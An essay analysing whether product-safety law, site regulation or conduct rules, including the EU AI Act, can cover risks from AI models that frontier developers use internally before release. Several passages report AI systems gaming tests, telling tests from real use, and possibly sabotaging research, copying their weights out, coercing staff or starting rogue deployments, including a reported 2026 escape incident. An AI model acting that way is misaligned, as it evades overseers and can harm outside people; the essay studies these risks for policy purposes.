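# Product-safety law and the risks that arise inside frontier AI developers

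## Three things a safety law can regulate: products, places and conduct

Product-safety law sets conditions that a product must meet before a business may offer it to others, and it gives public authorities ways to recall the product if it proves dangerous. Legislators borrowed a good deal from it when they began writing AI laws. Kaminski and Selbst explain in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* that the European Union's Act has Europe's product-safety regime at its core, although provisions on general-purpose AI added later in the drafting depart from it.

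Product-safety laws, such as those covering toys, put their main duties at the point of sale or release. But AI companies use their own most capable models before customers get them, sometimes for months. Critics think such laws will therefore miss dangers that arise while a developer trains a model, stores it and uses it internally. A safety law can also regulate a dangerous place, such as a chemical works, or a kind of conduct, such as driving, whoever engages in it.

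### Products: a toy

The Toy Safety Directive, formally *Directive 2009/48/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), covers toys on sale in the EU. It places most duties on the manufacturer, including a firm that has another company make the toy and then markets it under its own name. The trigger, meaning the fact or event that makes a legal duty apply, is "placing on the market". This means supplying the toy in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether it is sold or given away.

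The manufacturer must do much of its work before a toy can go on the market. The directive's chapter on conformity assessment requires it to analyse the toy's hazards, from flammability to radioactivity, and assess the likely exposure to them. The toy must also meet "essential safety requirements". It must be safe for the child and for anyone nearby, both in normal play and in any misuse that the manufacturer could predict from how children behave. The directive states these requirements broadly, and standards bodies supply the technical detail.

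The next step is conformity assessment, in which the manufacturer shows that the toy meets the requirements. The European Commission's *Toy safety* page lists two routes. The manufacturer can do the verification itself by applying European standards, or it can have the toy examined by a notified body, an outside organisation that an EU country has designated. Either way, the manufacturer then declares that the toy conforms, puts the CE marking on it and keeps the technical file for ten years.

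None of this obliges the manufacturer to tell a regulator anything. The file stays with the company unless a national authority gives a reason for wanting it. An importer who finds a risk in a toy before putting it on the market must report it, but otherwise the authorities tend to learn of a dangerous toy only once it is in the shops. They may learn of it through market surveillance, their checks that products comply, or from the manufacturer, who must inform them immediately if a toy it has marketed breaks the rules and presents a risk. The manufacturer must also correct the problem, if necessary by withdrawal, which stops toys still in the supply chain from reaching buyers, or by recall, which aims to bring back the ones that buyers already have.

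Toys accounted for 15% of the notifications in the EU's rapid alert system for dangerous consumer products in 2024, second only to cosmetics, according to a European Parliament press release that the toy fair Spielwarenmesse reprinted as *New rules seek to decrease the number of unsafe toys*.

Discovering a defect late is tolerable for toys. A badly made rattle harms nobody while it is in a warehouse, and when one child chokes on a loose part, the authorities can still pull the rest from the shelves. The directive does not cover a fire in the toy factory, because its safety requirements concern the toy in use.

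The EU is revising these rules. A new Toy Safety Regulation, which adds a digital "passport" for each toy, will apply from 1 August 2030. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes a wider Commission review, called the "European product act", that covers the general framework for product rules and the market surveillance regulation.

A firm that makes a product and keeps it for its own use may never trigger product law, which matters more for AI companies than for toymakers. The 2022 edition of the Blue Guide, the European Commission's handbook on EU product rules, kept the long-standing guidance that a product made for the maker's own use does not count as placed on the market. The law firm Cooley noted this in *The new blue* (2022), but thought that another passage in the guide appeared to conflict with it. Some EU product laws, including the AI Act, also apply when a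 product is "put into service", which can cover a maker's own use.

### Places: a chemical works

Site regulation puts duties on whoever runs a dangerous place, whether or not they sell anything. In Britain, the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH) put duties on the operators of large chemical works. The regulations cover organisations that make or store dangerous chemicals or explosives above threshold quantities, according to *COMAH Notifications*, a guidance page from the Health and Safety Executive. A company that made a toxic gas solely for use in its own plant would have the same duties as one that sold all of it.

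Part 2 of the regulations, *General Duties of Operators of All Establishments*, requires the operator of a new site to notify the regulator a reasonable time before construction starts. HSE's guidance gives the usual notice as three to four months before operation starts. The operator has to state which dangerous substances will be there, in what quantity and physical form, what it plans to do with them, and what in the surroundings could cause an accident or make one worse. The regulator uses this information to plan its assessments and inspections.

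*Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), the EU law that COMAH put into effect, also requires the operator to give notice before any significant change in the quantity of a dangerous substance or in the process that uses it. An operator who wants to double a tank's contents, for example, must give notice before filling it. Other laws govern the chemicals after a customer takes them away.

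### Conduct: driving

A conduct-based rule attaches duties to an activity. Under Britain's *Road Traffic Act 1988*, a person who drives dangerously on a road or other public place commits an offence. The duty falls on whoever is driving, regardless of who built, sold or owns the car.

The state's one check in advance is the driving licence, and section 87 of the Act makes it an offence to drive on a road without the right one. A licence shows that somebody may drive, but it gives the authorities no information about any particular journey. The section headed *Duty of driver to stop, report accident and give information or documents* applies when an accident injures someone else or damages property, another vehicle or certain animals, such as dogs and goats. The driver must stop and give a name and address to anyone with reasonable grounds for asking. The driver has to report the accident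 to the police only if that exchange did not happen or, where someone is hurt, if the driver could not show proof of insurance. The report is then due within 24 hours. The police may therefore first learn of a crash a day after it happens, and many minor crashes never have to be reported to them.

A legislature can write conduct rules that apply much earlier than driving law does. *Basic safety requirements for AI risk management*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, contrasts cars and aircraft, which must meet safety standards before a company can sell them, with virus research, where the requirements apply during the research itself. Laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels, with stricter precautions for more lethal viruses, and these precautions apply even if nobody plans to sell the virus.

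Most everyday hazards come under several of these laws at once. Product rules govern a car's brakes, the Road Traffic Act governs the driver, and COMAH governs fuel depots above a certain size. The three kinds of law work alongside one another. Some proposals for AI take a fourth approach, entity-based regulation, which starts from the size or research spending of the company.

### Inside a frontier developer

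A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and analyse across many fields; statutes define the term more exactly. Such a company deploys an AI system externally when it makes the system available to customers, the public or other third parties, and internally when it makes the system available for use only within the company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes internal deployment from development, in which the tools are not yet operational. The line between the two can be hard to find in practice, because a model may pass from experiment to daily reliance without being deployed on any particular day.

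Internal deployment can last a long time. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) report in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that OpenAI had GPT-4 available inside the company for six months before releasing it, and they expect companies to keep some of their best systems in-house for as long as those systems are in use. They point to Safe Superintelligence, whose stated plan is to have a single product, a safe superintelligence. If it keeps to that plan, nothing it builds along the way will have outside users.

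The use that worries critics most is automated AI research, in which AI systems design, train and test other AI systems. Developers say openly that they want this. Kwon and Casper quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as saying that the company's model Claude already had a "very active role in designing the next Claude". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set goals of an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a full automated researcher by March 2028.

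The AI system a developer uses internally can differ a good deal from the one it sells, even when both come from the same underlying model. Developers train the public version to refuse harmful requests and add filters. Internally, they often run "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, because models that refuse less are more useful for research. Staff may also be able to rewrite the standing instructions that shape a model's behaviour, whereas customers get limited access that the company logs and meters.

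An internal system can also have wider permissions. Kwon and Casper list access to the company's private code and the ability to write experimental code, start training runs and call on other internal AI systems. Stix and colleagues suggest that an internal system might also be able to read and alter its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), its successors' training, or the mechanisms meant to oversee it. It would need a great deal of computing power to help train a successor.

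There are reasons for some of this. A company knows its employees but not its customers, and it controls the environment its employees work in. Outsiders know only part of what goes on inside, which is itself a difference between the two kinds of deployment. Stix and colleagues called their own comparison speculative because they had found no public evidence of what internal systems could reach. When a product is on the market, users complain about it, researchers probe it and competitors take it apart. A regulator gets none of these signals from a system used only inside the company, and has to rely on what the company discloses.

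### The criticism, and what it leaves open

*Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) stated the criticism early and plainly. In its "product safety model", a developer builds a system, evaluates it, and then either releases it or sends it back for more work. That suits a car, because bad brakes endanger the public only once the car is on the road. Korzekwa thinks the model is inadequate for advanced AI because nobody can yet reliably tell from examining a finished system how it will behave after release, and because a sufficiently capable system could do serious harm during development and testing, before there is any release to regulate. Kwon and Casper find the same weakness in recent laws and bills, and trace it to "inherited assumptions from product-market regulation": that development and deployment happen at separate times, that the risk comes from outside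 use, and that duties begin at market entry. All three look doubtful for a company that runs its most capable system in-house, on its own research, with fewer safeguards than any customer would get.

Korzekwa thought it plausible that a good system would include some product rules, and did not propose scrapping them. So even a reader who fully accepts the criticism still has to ask what rules on places or conduct would do differently for an AI developer, and what product rules do well enough to keep.

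### An invented developer

Rules are easier to compare when they apply to the same facts. Take an invented company, Sorrel, a frontier developer in California, large enough to meet any size threshold in the statutes. One year at Sorrel goes like this:

- In January, Sorrel's staff begin using a new model for the company's own work. So do its AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision.
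- In March, Sorrel gives the model permission to launch training runs.
- In July, Sorrel starts selling a restricted version in the United States and the EU.
- Sorrel also has a stronger version, which it uses for its own research. That one never leaves the company.

The model can change between these dates. Kwon and Casper describe a similar case, in which a company assesses a system in January and then adjusts it daily through February with further training and new tools. By March its abilities may have changed substantially, even though no single change was big enough to require disclosure under the company's own criteria.

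If the only law were one like the toy directive, with no second trigger for own use, Sorrel's duties would arise only from the July sale. It would have to test the restricted version beforehand, but it could run the January model for six months without telling anyone, and nothing would trigger the law for the stronger version. A law like COMAH would have required Sorrel to write to a regulator before January and again before March. That assumes legislators could find an equivalent of the threshold quantity, which is simple for a toxic gas and much less simple for a model. A conduct rule could apply in March, to the act of letting a model start training runs. The regulator would hear about it in February if the rule were like those for virus laboratories, but only after something had gone wrong if it were like those for drivers.

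## The argument that danger can come before sale

A law that waits until July, when Sorrel starts selling its model, makes sense if three things are true:

1. Harm reaches outsiders mainly through sale or release.
2. Testing before sale reveals the danger.
3. An unsold product stays where its maker keeps it, so it cannot hurt anyone outside.

No critic sets the argument out in quite this form, but between them the critics deny all three premises for frontier AI.

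The premises can fail separately. If a prototype car ran over somebody outside the factory gates, the third premise would be false for cars, but the first would still hold, because cars already on the road cause nearly all the injuries. With AI, critics fear that a single escape could do more damage than years of misuse by customers. If they are right, escapes would be a serious concern despite being rare.

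### What tests can reveal

Korzekwa first challenged the second premise, giving examples of behaviour that fooled the testers. In one, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

Another of Korzekwa's examples comes from the researcher Charles Ofria, who wanted to remove mutations that made the digital organisms in his evolution simulation replicate faster. After each mutation, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and eliminated the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. The organisms had evolved to recognise the test environment's inputs and stop replicating when they encountered them.

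Selection produced that result without any planning by the organisms. Some current AI models can also tell a test from real use and behave differently in each, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for an international review of AI risks.

Testing works better for medicines than for AI. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, asked whether the American drug approval system would suit frontier AI, and pointed out that drug regulators know where to look for most of the risk. Liver damage is a familiar hazard with established measurements, and trials are large enough to estimate how likely it is. Nobody has comparable indicators for an AI catastrophe, and testers tend to look for failures that people have already imagined. Bank stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, did not include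 a steep enough fall in house prices.

This is a weakness in product rules and in any other rule that depends on testing. If Sorrel's tests in June cannot show how the model will behave with customers, its tests in December could not have shown how the model would behave with Sorrel's own staff. The failure of the second premise is therefore a reason to want precautions that still work when the tests are wrong, such as guarding the model's weights and monitoring what it does. It is not in itself a reason to move the trigger earlier.

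There is also some evidence of safety that only release can provide. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Sorrel's stronger version will never provide this kind of evidence because it never leaves the company.

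None of the critics wants to give up testing before release. Korzekwa, who disclaimed any expertise in real product-safety law, warned readers not to dismiss a proposal just because it resembles product regulation, and thought such rules might help most in the early years, while regulators are still learning. Testing before release is also still central to current practice. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes risk evaluation, in AI as in other fields, as informing the decision to release.

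### Three routes to harm without a release

METR mainly disputed the first and third premises in its January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. It accepted that testing before release prevents many harms, such as customers using a model for cybercrime, and called such testing "likely a necessary measure". But it described three ways a model could hurt the public without being released.

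Theft is the simplest example of a danger that can come before sale. A model's weights are a file, and a thief who copies the file can run the model where the developer can't monitor it. Even a model that passes every safety test can be worth stealing. Carpenter and Ezell contrast this with drugs that never reach the market, which sit on the "shelf" with little risk that anyone will seize them and put them to another use. They ask whether a regulator should therefore have to approve some activities long before release, such as a large training run or the operation of a datacentre that stores these models.

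METR argued in a footnote that training is "much less reversible" than internal use or public release. A developer can end the risk of misuse by customers by withdrawing the model from its online service, and the risk of misuse by employees by stopping internal use. Stopping a training run does not end the risk of theft, because the weights already exist and someone has to guard them.

That comparison holds for a model that customers reach through the developer's own servers, but not if the developer publishes the weights, because it can never get the downloaded copies back. A developer could delete weights it no longer wanted to guard, but it would lose what it had spent on training, and deletion doesn't help once a thief has a copy. For Sorrel, the risk of theft begins some time before January, and the July sale does not remove it.

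The second route METR describes is misuse by insiders, for "ideological or practical reasons". Some employees may have access to a helpful-only version of the model, and if one of them misuses it in February, tests in June come too late to prevent that.

The third route is the AI's own behaviour. METR worries that an AI agent with unintended goals might sabotage research, copy its weights off the company's hardware, or persuade or coerce people into helping it, possibly while still in training. Korzekwa's second reason for rejecting the product safety model was much the same. An AI system with internet access might copy itself elsewhere, and one without access might talk an employee into providing it. Under the product safety model, a developer verifies that an AI system is safe before giving it influence over the world, but Korzekwa worried that a system might acquire influence nobody had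 given it.

The idea that an AI model could be dangerous before it was sold was still conjecture in 2023. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that models under internal testing had got onto the internet and hacked outside companies, although the damage appears to have been limited.

A harm may also occur after release even though the last good chance to prevent it came before. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 post on an AI Futures blog, describes how this could happen. A company uses an AI system internally to build a more capable successor, and the first system's goals determine the successor's. The company then releases the successor, which leads to catastrophe. Anyone counting harms would record this one as happening after release, which would seem to support the first premise, even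 though the decision that mattered was the earlier one to let the first system do the research.

### A prototype car or a pathogen

In *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* (2025), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, tested the third premise by comparing a car manufacturer with a pathogen laboratory. The manufacturer can drive even a badly built prototype around its own campus without endangering pedestrians on the street outside. The laboratory has to monitor conditions such as air pressure, or the pathogen might escape. Adler thinks AI companies are in the laboratory's position. They also use AI to write some of the security code meant to contain it, a problem that no virus poses.

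One reader replied that test aircraft would be a better comparison. A manufacturer can check the components indoors, but eventually it has to assemble and fly the whole aircraft, which can then damage whatever is below. Adler answered that the pathogen was also meant to convey the possibility of an irreparable breach of containment. The harm from an aircraft crash, by contrast, does not keep spreading. *Certified Safe* (2024) also compares frontier AI development to building a new aeroplane, from design through a testable prototype to release, and concludes that regulators could set checkpoints along the way.

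Which comparison fits depends on the particular model and its surroundings, including what the company has connected it to. A model on an isolated machine, answering one researcher's questions, is much like the car on the campus. The same model with internet access and permission to edit the company's security code is more like the pathogen. Sorrel's model becomes more like the pathogen in March, when it gets permission to launch training runs, even if its weights have not changed since January.

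Another question is whether a model that escaped could keep itself running. Unlike a virus, which needs only a host, a frontier model needs a lot of specialised computing hardware, which somebody owns and may be watching. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) addressed this question by assessing whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored them. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small rogue deployment, but could not make it highly robust against attempts to find it and shut it down. It expected this robustness to increase substantially within months.

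That evidence suggests that the models of early 2026 posed fairly little danger. The evidence is limited, though, because companies could drop out of the exercise without anyone announcing it and could redact information about themselves. METR also acknowledged that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment.

It also matters whether anyone could reverse the damage. Stix and colleagues looked for lessons in several other industries, including experimental aircraft, but focused on biological agents and toxins, new chemical substances and new pesticides. They chose these because they saw them as similar to AI in how fast, how widely and how irreversibly harm could spread. That is a reasonable way to choose precautions if AI has those properties, but the comparison assumes that it does and so can't be evidence for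 it.

### Unsold products elsewhere

Many technologies other than AI can injure outsiders before anyone sells them. An aircraft can crash into a house during a test flight, and a chemical plant can poison its neighbours with a gas that was never meant for sale. The critics tend to treat AI as an exception, though, with METR contrasting it with "most products" and Korzekwa with "most technologies".

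Software has also caused harm without being sold. In 1988 a Cornell graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a self-copying program to gauge the size of the early internet. Because of a bug, it overwhelmed some 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. Korzekwa cites the Morris worm as proof that a program can spread without being clever.

Cases like these make AI look less unusual, but they do not show that product rules alone are enough. The toy directive does not need to cover fires in toy factories because other laws do. The critics' case therefore depends on the narrower claim that AI developers have no equivalent of driving law or COMAH for the work they do before a sale. Whether that is true depends on the wording of the laws. In *AI Is Not A Product*, Anton Leicht argues that product regulation misses internally deployed models, and prefers policy aimed at the inputs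 to AI, such as computing power, and at the companies that build it.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes a different lesson from the Morris worm. "Normal accident" is the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that complex systems produce however well people run them. After the worm, computer scientists set up a response team at Carnegie Mellon University, and over the next decade and a half others built a network of such teams. The essay recommends preparing similarly for AI incidents, and warns that banning whole categories of experiment could stifle progress without making anyone safer. This is a fair objection to bans but a much weaker one to a duty to report, since the essay also complains that the victims of such an attack learn what happened only when the company responsible comes forward.

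### How a release gate affects earlier work

Product rules can change what a company does long before it sells anything. Carpenter and Ezell describe how this works under approval regulation, in which a regulator requires tests and uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. The regulator usually demands more evidence than the firm would on its own, so the firm does more testing. A drug company also earns more from its newest products than from its old ones, so it always has another application coming and good reason to stay on good terms with the regulator. In the United States, even a drug that is still under study needs an official status.

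The same incentives could affect Sorrel. If it needed approval to sell in July, it would have a reason to build the January model with the tests in mind and to avoid an embarrassing accident in March. The incentives would have little effect on the stronger version, which Sorrel does not plan to sell. Sorrel might still treat that version carefully to keep the regulator's goodwill, but only if the regulator was likely to hear about carelessness. Drug regulators can observe development and testing fairly easily. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that AI regulators could, although they note that the companies supplying computing power might notice a very large training run.

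A safety requirement that applies at release might even make the internal problem worse. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that delaying releases widens the gap between the models a company has and those the public knows about, while the company keeps using its best system for research. According to the post, Anthropic had been using a first version of its Claude Mythos model internally since 24 February 2026 and had still not released it to the public four months later. The post recommends delaying a release only if the company also slows down development and internal use.

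Anthropic held Mythos back voluntarily, so the example shows that a gap can be long but not that a legal gate would cause one. The post also concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short run, and that early release could help competitors speed up their own AI research. Its author is "far from confident" that rules which delay release do more harm than good. Still, anyone designing a release gate should consider what the developer will do with the model during the delay.

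### How large the internal risk is

Some people accept that an unreleased model could do harm but still think the law should focus on what happens after release. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, hold that benefits and risks "are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". They argue that a long chain of events separates a new ability from its effects on society, and that people can intervene at many points along it. They do not expect self-improving AI to escape these limits, because the main obstacles lie outside the technology. But they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if self-improvement is achieved.

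That concession matters more now than it did in 2025. The Center for AI Safety reports that in July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter saying that some companies may be close to fully automating AI research. The word "deployed" is also ambiguous. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly use it to mean AI used in the wider economy, but it could also cover a company having a model write its security code.

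The dispute matters less for modest rules than for severe ones. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025) with three people who had worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads rapidly to superhuman AI. The two groups disagree about how far and how fast AI will go, but they agreed that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and that independent auditors should regularly evaluate AI systems during training as well as at the end of it. Someone who thinks a runaway research programme is unlikely can therefore still support outside inspection before a product is sold. A requirement to stop work would need much firmer evidence of danger.

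The companies' own evidence on this point can be thin. Anthropic judged the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development to be very low, reasoning that the model could not easily replace the company's entry-level researchers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic relied primarily on a survey of 16 staff members, because Opus 4.6 and its predecessors had scored too well on most of the company's autonomy tests for the results to be informative.

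Argument alone cannot improve on that survey. It can identify ways an unreleased model could hurt outsiders, but it cannot establish how often this will happen or how bad it will be. Even if a danger arises in March, a rule triggered in March would not necessarily reduce it. For example, Sorrel might write to a regulator in February, receive an acknowledgement, and give the model its new permissions as planned.

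## The European Union's AI Act as product law

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, belongs to the same family of laws as the toy directive. Kaminski and Selbst trace its core to the New Legislative Framework, a set of general EU rules from 2008 and 2019 that also underlies the laws on lifts, medical devices and construction products. Under all these laws, as with toys, a product must meet essential requirements and pass a conformity assessment before it can carry the CE marking, which allows it to circulate anywhere in the EU.

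### Why the EU used product law

The EU has only the powers that its member states have given it by treaty. It has based its product-safety laws, including the AI Act, on its power to regulate the internal market. Article 1 of the Act gives its purpose as improving the internal market and promoting the uptake of AI, while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. One set of rules for the whole EU stops each country from imposing its own restrictions on AI products. A law with that aim naturally begins to apply when a product enters the market, because a product that never leaves its maker's premises doesn't hinder trade.

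The EU did not have to write its AI Act as product law. Its directive on major-accident hazards, for example, covers chemical sites whether or not they sell anything.

The Act's essential requirements are broad, as they are for toys, and private standards organisations supply the detail. A joint committee of two of them, CEN and CENELEC, is writing the standards for AI. Kaminski and Selbst call the Act a "legal exoskeleton", a hard legal shell around a soft interior of technical standards. Those standards are late, and the EU cited the delays when it amended the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

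Petit and Almada (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, describe the Act as a hybrid of product safety and fundamental rights protection, and warn that the combination can fail if it ignores the structural differences between the two. According to Kaminski and Selbst, one such difference is that product law relies on recalls, which means tolerating some harm first, whereas under EU rights law the issue is usually whether somebody has violated a right, however small the measurable harm. They object that the Act treats AI systems like lifts or toys, when many are closer to bureaucratic procedures for making decisions about people.

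This complaint differs from Korzekwa's, which was about danger inside the developer, but one of Kaminski and Selbst's observations applies to both. The core of the Act rests on the assumption that AI is "developed by one actor and used by another, for a particular purpose". A company that uses its own model to do its research is both the developer and the user, and a general-purpose model has no particular purpose.

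### Systems and models

The Act has separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose AI models. A model needs other components, such as a user interface, before it becomes a system. For example, a chatbot is a system, and the model that writes its answers is one part of it.

The AI Act's rules for AI systems are its original product-law provisions. They sort systems by purpose. They ban a few uses and impose heavy duties, including a conformity assessment, on systems with "high-risk" uses, such as judging who is creditworthy. Most other systems have few duties or none.

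Lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models late, after the release of ChatGPT in the middle of the drafting. These rules borrow concepts from the rest of the Act, but conformity assessment does not apply to models. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises the companies directly. Providers must document their models, with an exemption for some open-source ones, and there are further duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The provider of such a model must:

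- evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure from theft and misuse.

The Act's duties on models matter most for a frontier developer's internal work. According to Kaminski and Selbst, general-purpose AI systems fall outside the Act's risk tiers. Even if the Act clearly covered an in-house agent that writes code and runs experiments, few duties would therefore apply to it as a system. The duties concerning theft and dangerous abilities apply to the underlying model.

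### The scope provisions

Article 2 of the EU AI Act sets out what the Act covers, using terms defined in Article 3. Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, adds detail on models. Recitals are not binding, but the Court of Justice of the European Union uses them to interpret the articles.

| Provision | What it does | Effect on a model used only in-house |
|---|---|---|
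| Article 2(1) | Covers companies anywhere that place systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, or put systems into service in the EU. Also covers deployers (users) of systems in the EU, and foreign companies whose systems produce output for use there. | A model comes in only through "placing on the market". "Putting into service" is for systems. |
| Article 3(9) | Defines placing on the market as first making a system or model available on the EU market. Under Article 3(10), this means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free. | Nobody outside the company receives the model, so in the ordinary sense there is no supply. |
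| Article 3(11) | Defines putting into service as supplying a system for first use by a deployer, or for the provider's own use in the EU. | Can cover an in-house system containing the model, if the use is in the EU. |
| Article 2(6) | Exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. | May exempt a model that does nothing but research. |
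| Article 2(8) | Exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. | Exempts early work on the model. Whether the exemption continues during internal deployment is disputed. |
| Recital 97 | Starts the model duties when the provider places the model on the market, which includes building it into the provider's own system and putting that into service. Excludes purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. | Supports both sides of the argument. |

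The Act goes further than the toy directive because a company that only uses its own AI system can still have duties. But legislators included "own use" only in the rule for systems, not the one for models. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

### When internal use counts as placing on the market

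In July 2025 the European Commission published its reading of these provisions, *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), a summary by the law firm Freshfields, lists the guidelines' examples of placing a model on the market, such as offering it for download or building it into a public chatbot. The last, less obvious example is using the model in-house for work that is essential to what the company offers outsiders, or for work that affects people's rights in the EU.

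Suppose a bank trained its own general-purpose model and used it to decide on loans. Customers would never use the model themselves, but its decisions would affect them, so on this reading the bank would have placed the model on the market.

The Commission inferred this test from Recital 97, which excludes internal processes that are neither essential to providing a product or service to others nor a threat to anyone's rights. The Commission concluded that internal processes are included if they are essential in this way or threaten someone's rights. This does not strictly follow, since excluding some internal uses does not automatically include all the others, but it is reasonable because the exclusion would be pointless if internal use could never count. The inference also stretches the concept of placing a product on the market. For ordinary products, the Commission's own Blue Guide kept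 the rule that making something for your own use does not place it on the market.

The guidelines do not bind companies or courts, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the European Commission says in its questions and answers that it will base enforcement on the guidelines.

Even when stretched, the test depends on customers and rights, not on how dangerous the model is. A fairly weak model that handles customers' complaints could pass the test, while a much stronger one that only designs experiments could fail it. A model in storage is not part of any process, though somebody might steal it. If an in-house AI agent hacked a European company, that might well affect people's rights in the EU, but the harm would already have happened.

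Automated AI research is the hard case. The January model's work looks essential to providing a product if Sorrel could not have built its July product without that help, but not if the model only saved Sorrel a few weeks. A developer could argue for a long time about which was true.

### Duties that begin before the sale

Once a model comes under the Act, its provider must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's "lifecycle". The European Commission dates the lifecycle from the start of the large pre-training run, the main training run that gives a model its general abilities. The lifecycle also includes everything the provider later does to the model. Risk assessment should be continuous, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions.

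It is not obvious how this fits with Article 2(8), which exempts development before a model goes on the market. One possible answer is that a company may do early research freely, but if it later sells the model, it must be able to show that it managed the risks from the beginning. The guidelines can't override the article, so a court might prefer a narrower answer.

The Act also requires early notice. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the 10²⁵ threshold, or of learning that it will pass. Companies allocate computing power well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before pre-training starts. Notice can therefore be due before the model exists, much as COMAH requires notice before an operator builds a chemical plant.

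In its notice, a chemical operator has to describe its substances, its plans for them and the site's surroundings. An AI provider has to give the estimated amount of computation, to two significant figures, and explain how it arrived at the estimate. The provider may also argue that the model does not belong in the systemic-risk category, in which case the Commission advises it to include details such as the model's expected use of tools. The provider cannot base this argument on safeguards.

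A larger limitation is that these duties fall on "providers", and a model's provider is a company that develops it and places it on the market. The European Commission describes the notice as covering systemic-risk models "to be placed on the EU market". A developer that never intends to sell a model in the EU does not have to give notice, unless its internal use counts as placing the model on the market.

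Companies can follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not follow the Code must justify another adequate method. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes the parts of the Code's safety chapter that bear on internal use. Signatories agree to assess systemic risks throughout a model's lifecycle and to proceed with its development, release or use only if they find the risks acceptable. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

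So the Code covers much of what worries the critics, but it does not require the company to tell anyone outside what it is doing at the time. The detailed account goes into a Model Report, which the Code ties to placing the model on the market. In the report, the company must describe how it has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It must also outline how it intends to develop the model over the next six months. This information is useful to a regulator, but a company may have been using the model for half a year before it has to provide any of it, and until then it alone decides whether the risk is acceptable.

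### Pistillo's case for covering internal deployment

Matteo Pistillo works at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and was one of the authors of *AI Behind Closed Doors*. Pistillo accepts that the question is still open, but argues that the Act already covers most internal deployment. The memorandum offers four routes for AI systems:

- **Own use.** A company that gives its staff in the EU an in-house system has put that system into service there.
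- **Commercial activity.** It may also have placed the system on the market, because another EU regulation defines commercial activity to include use in a firm's own business. Pistillo has doubts about this one, since it would leave little difference between placing on the market and putting into service.
- **Deployers.** A company in the EU that uses a system is a deployer, even if it also built the system. The same may be true of a foreign company's staff in the EU.
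- **Output.** A foreign company may run a system abroad and send the results to its staff in the EU, who then use its output there.

Pistillo relies on Recital 97 to argue that the Act also covers models used internally. A model can do little research without software tools, computing power and permissions, and adding these makes it part of a system. Once the company puts that system into service internally, the model inside it counts as placed on the market under the recital. Pistillo adds that any other result would be perverse, because the Act would cover in-house systems built on weak, specialised models but not those built on the most capable ones.

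The best reply comes from the same recital, which also provides that the model duties should "in any case" not apply to purely internal processes that meet its two conditions. The natural reading of "in any case" is that this exclusion overrides the rule about building a model into a system. Pistillo quotes the sentence in a footnote without answering it. The binding articles also give Pistillo little support, since Article 2(1) mentions only placing on the market for models. Elsewhere in the memorandum, Pistillo rejects a reading of a different recital because recitals cannot depart from the articles.

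Pistillo's argument is therefore fairly strong for in-house systems that people use in the EU. It is weaker for the models inside those systems, to which the important duties apply, unless the work also meets the Commission's test.

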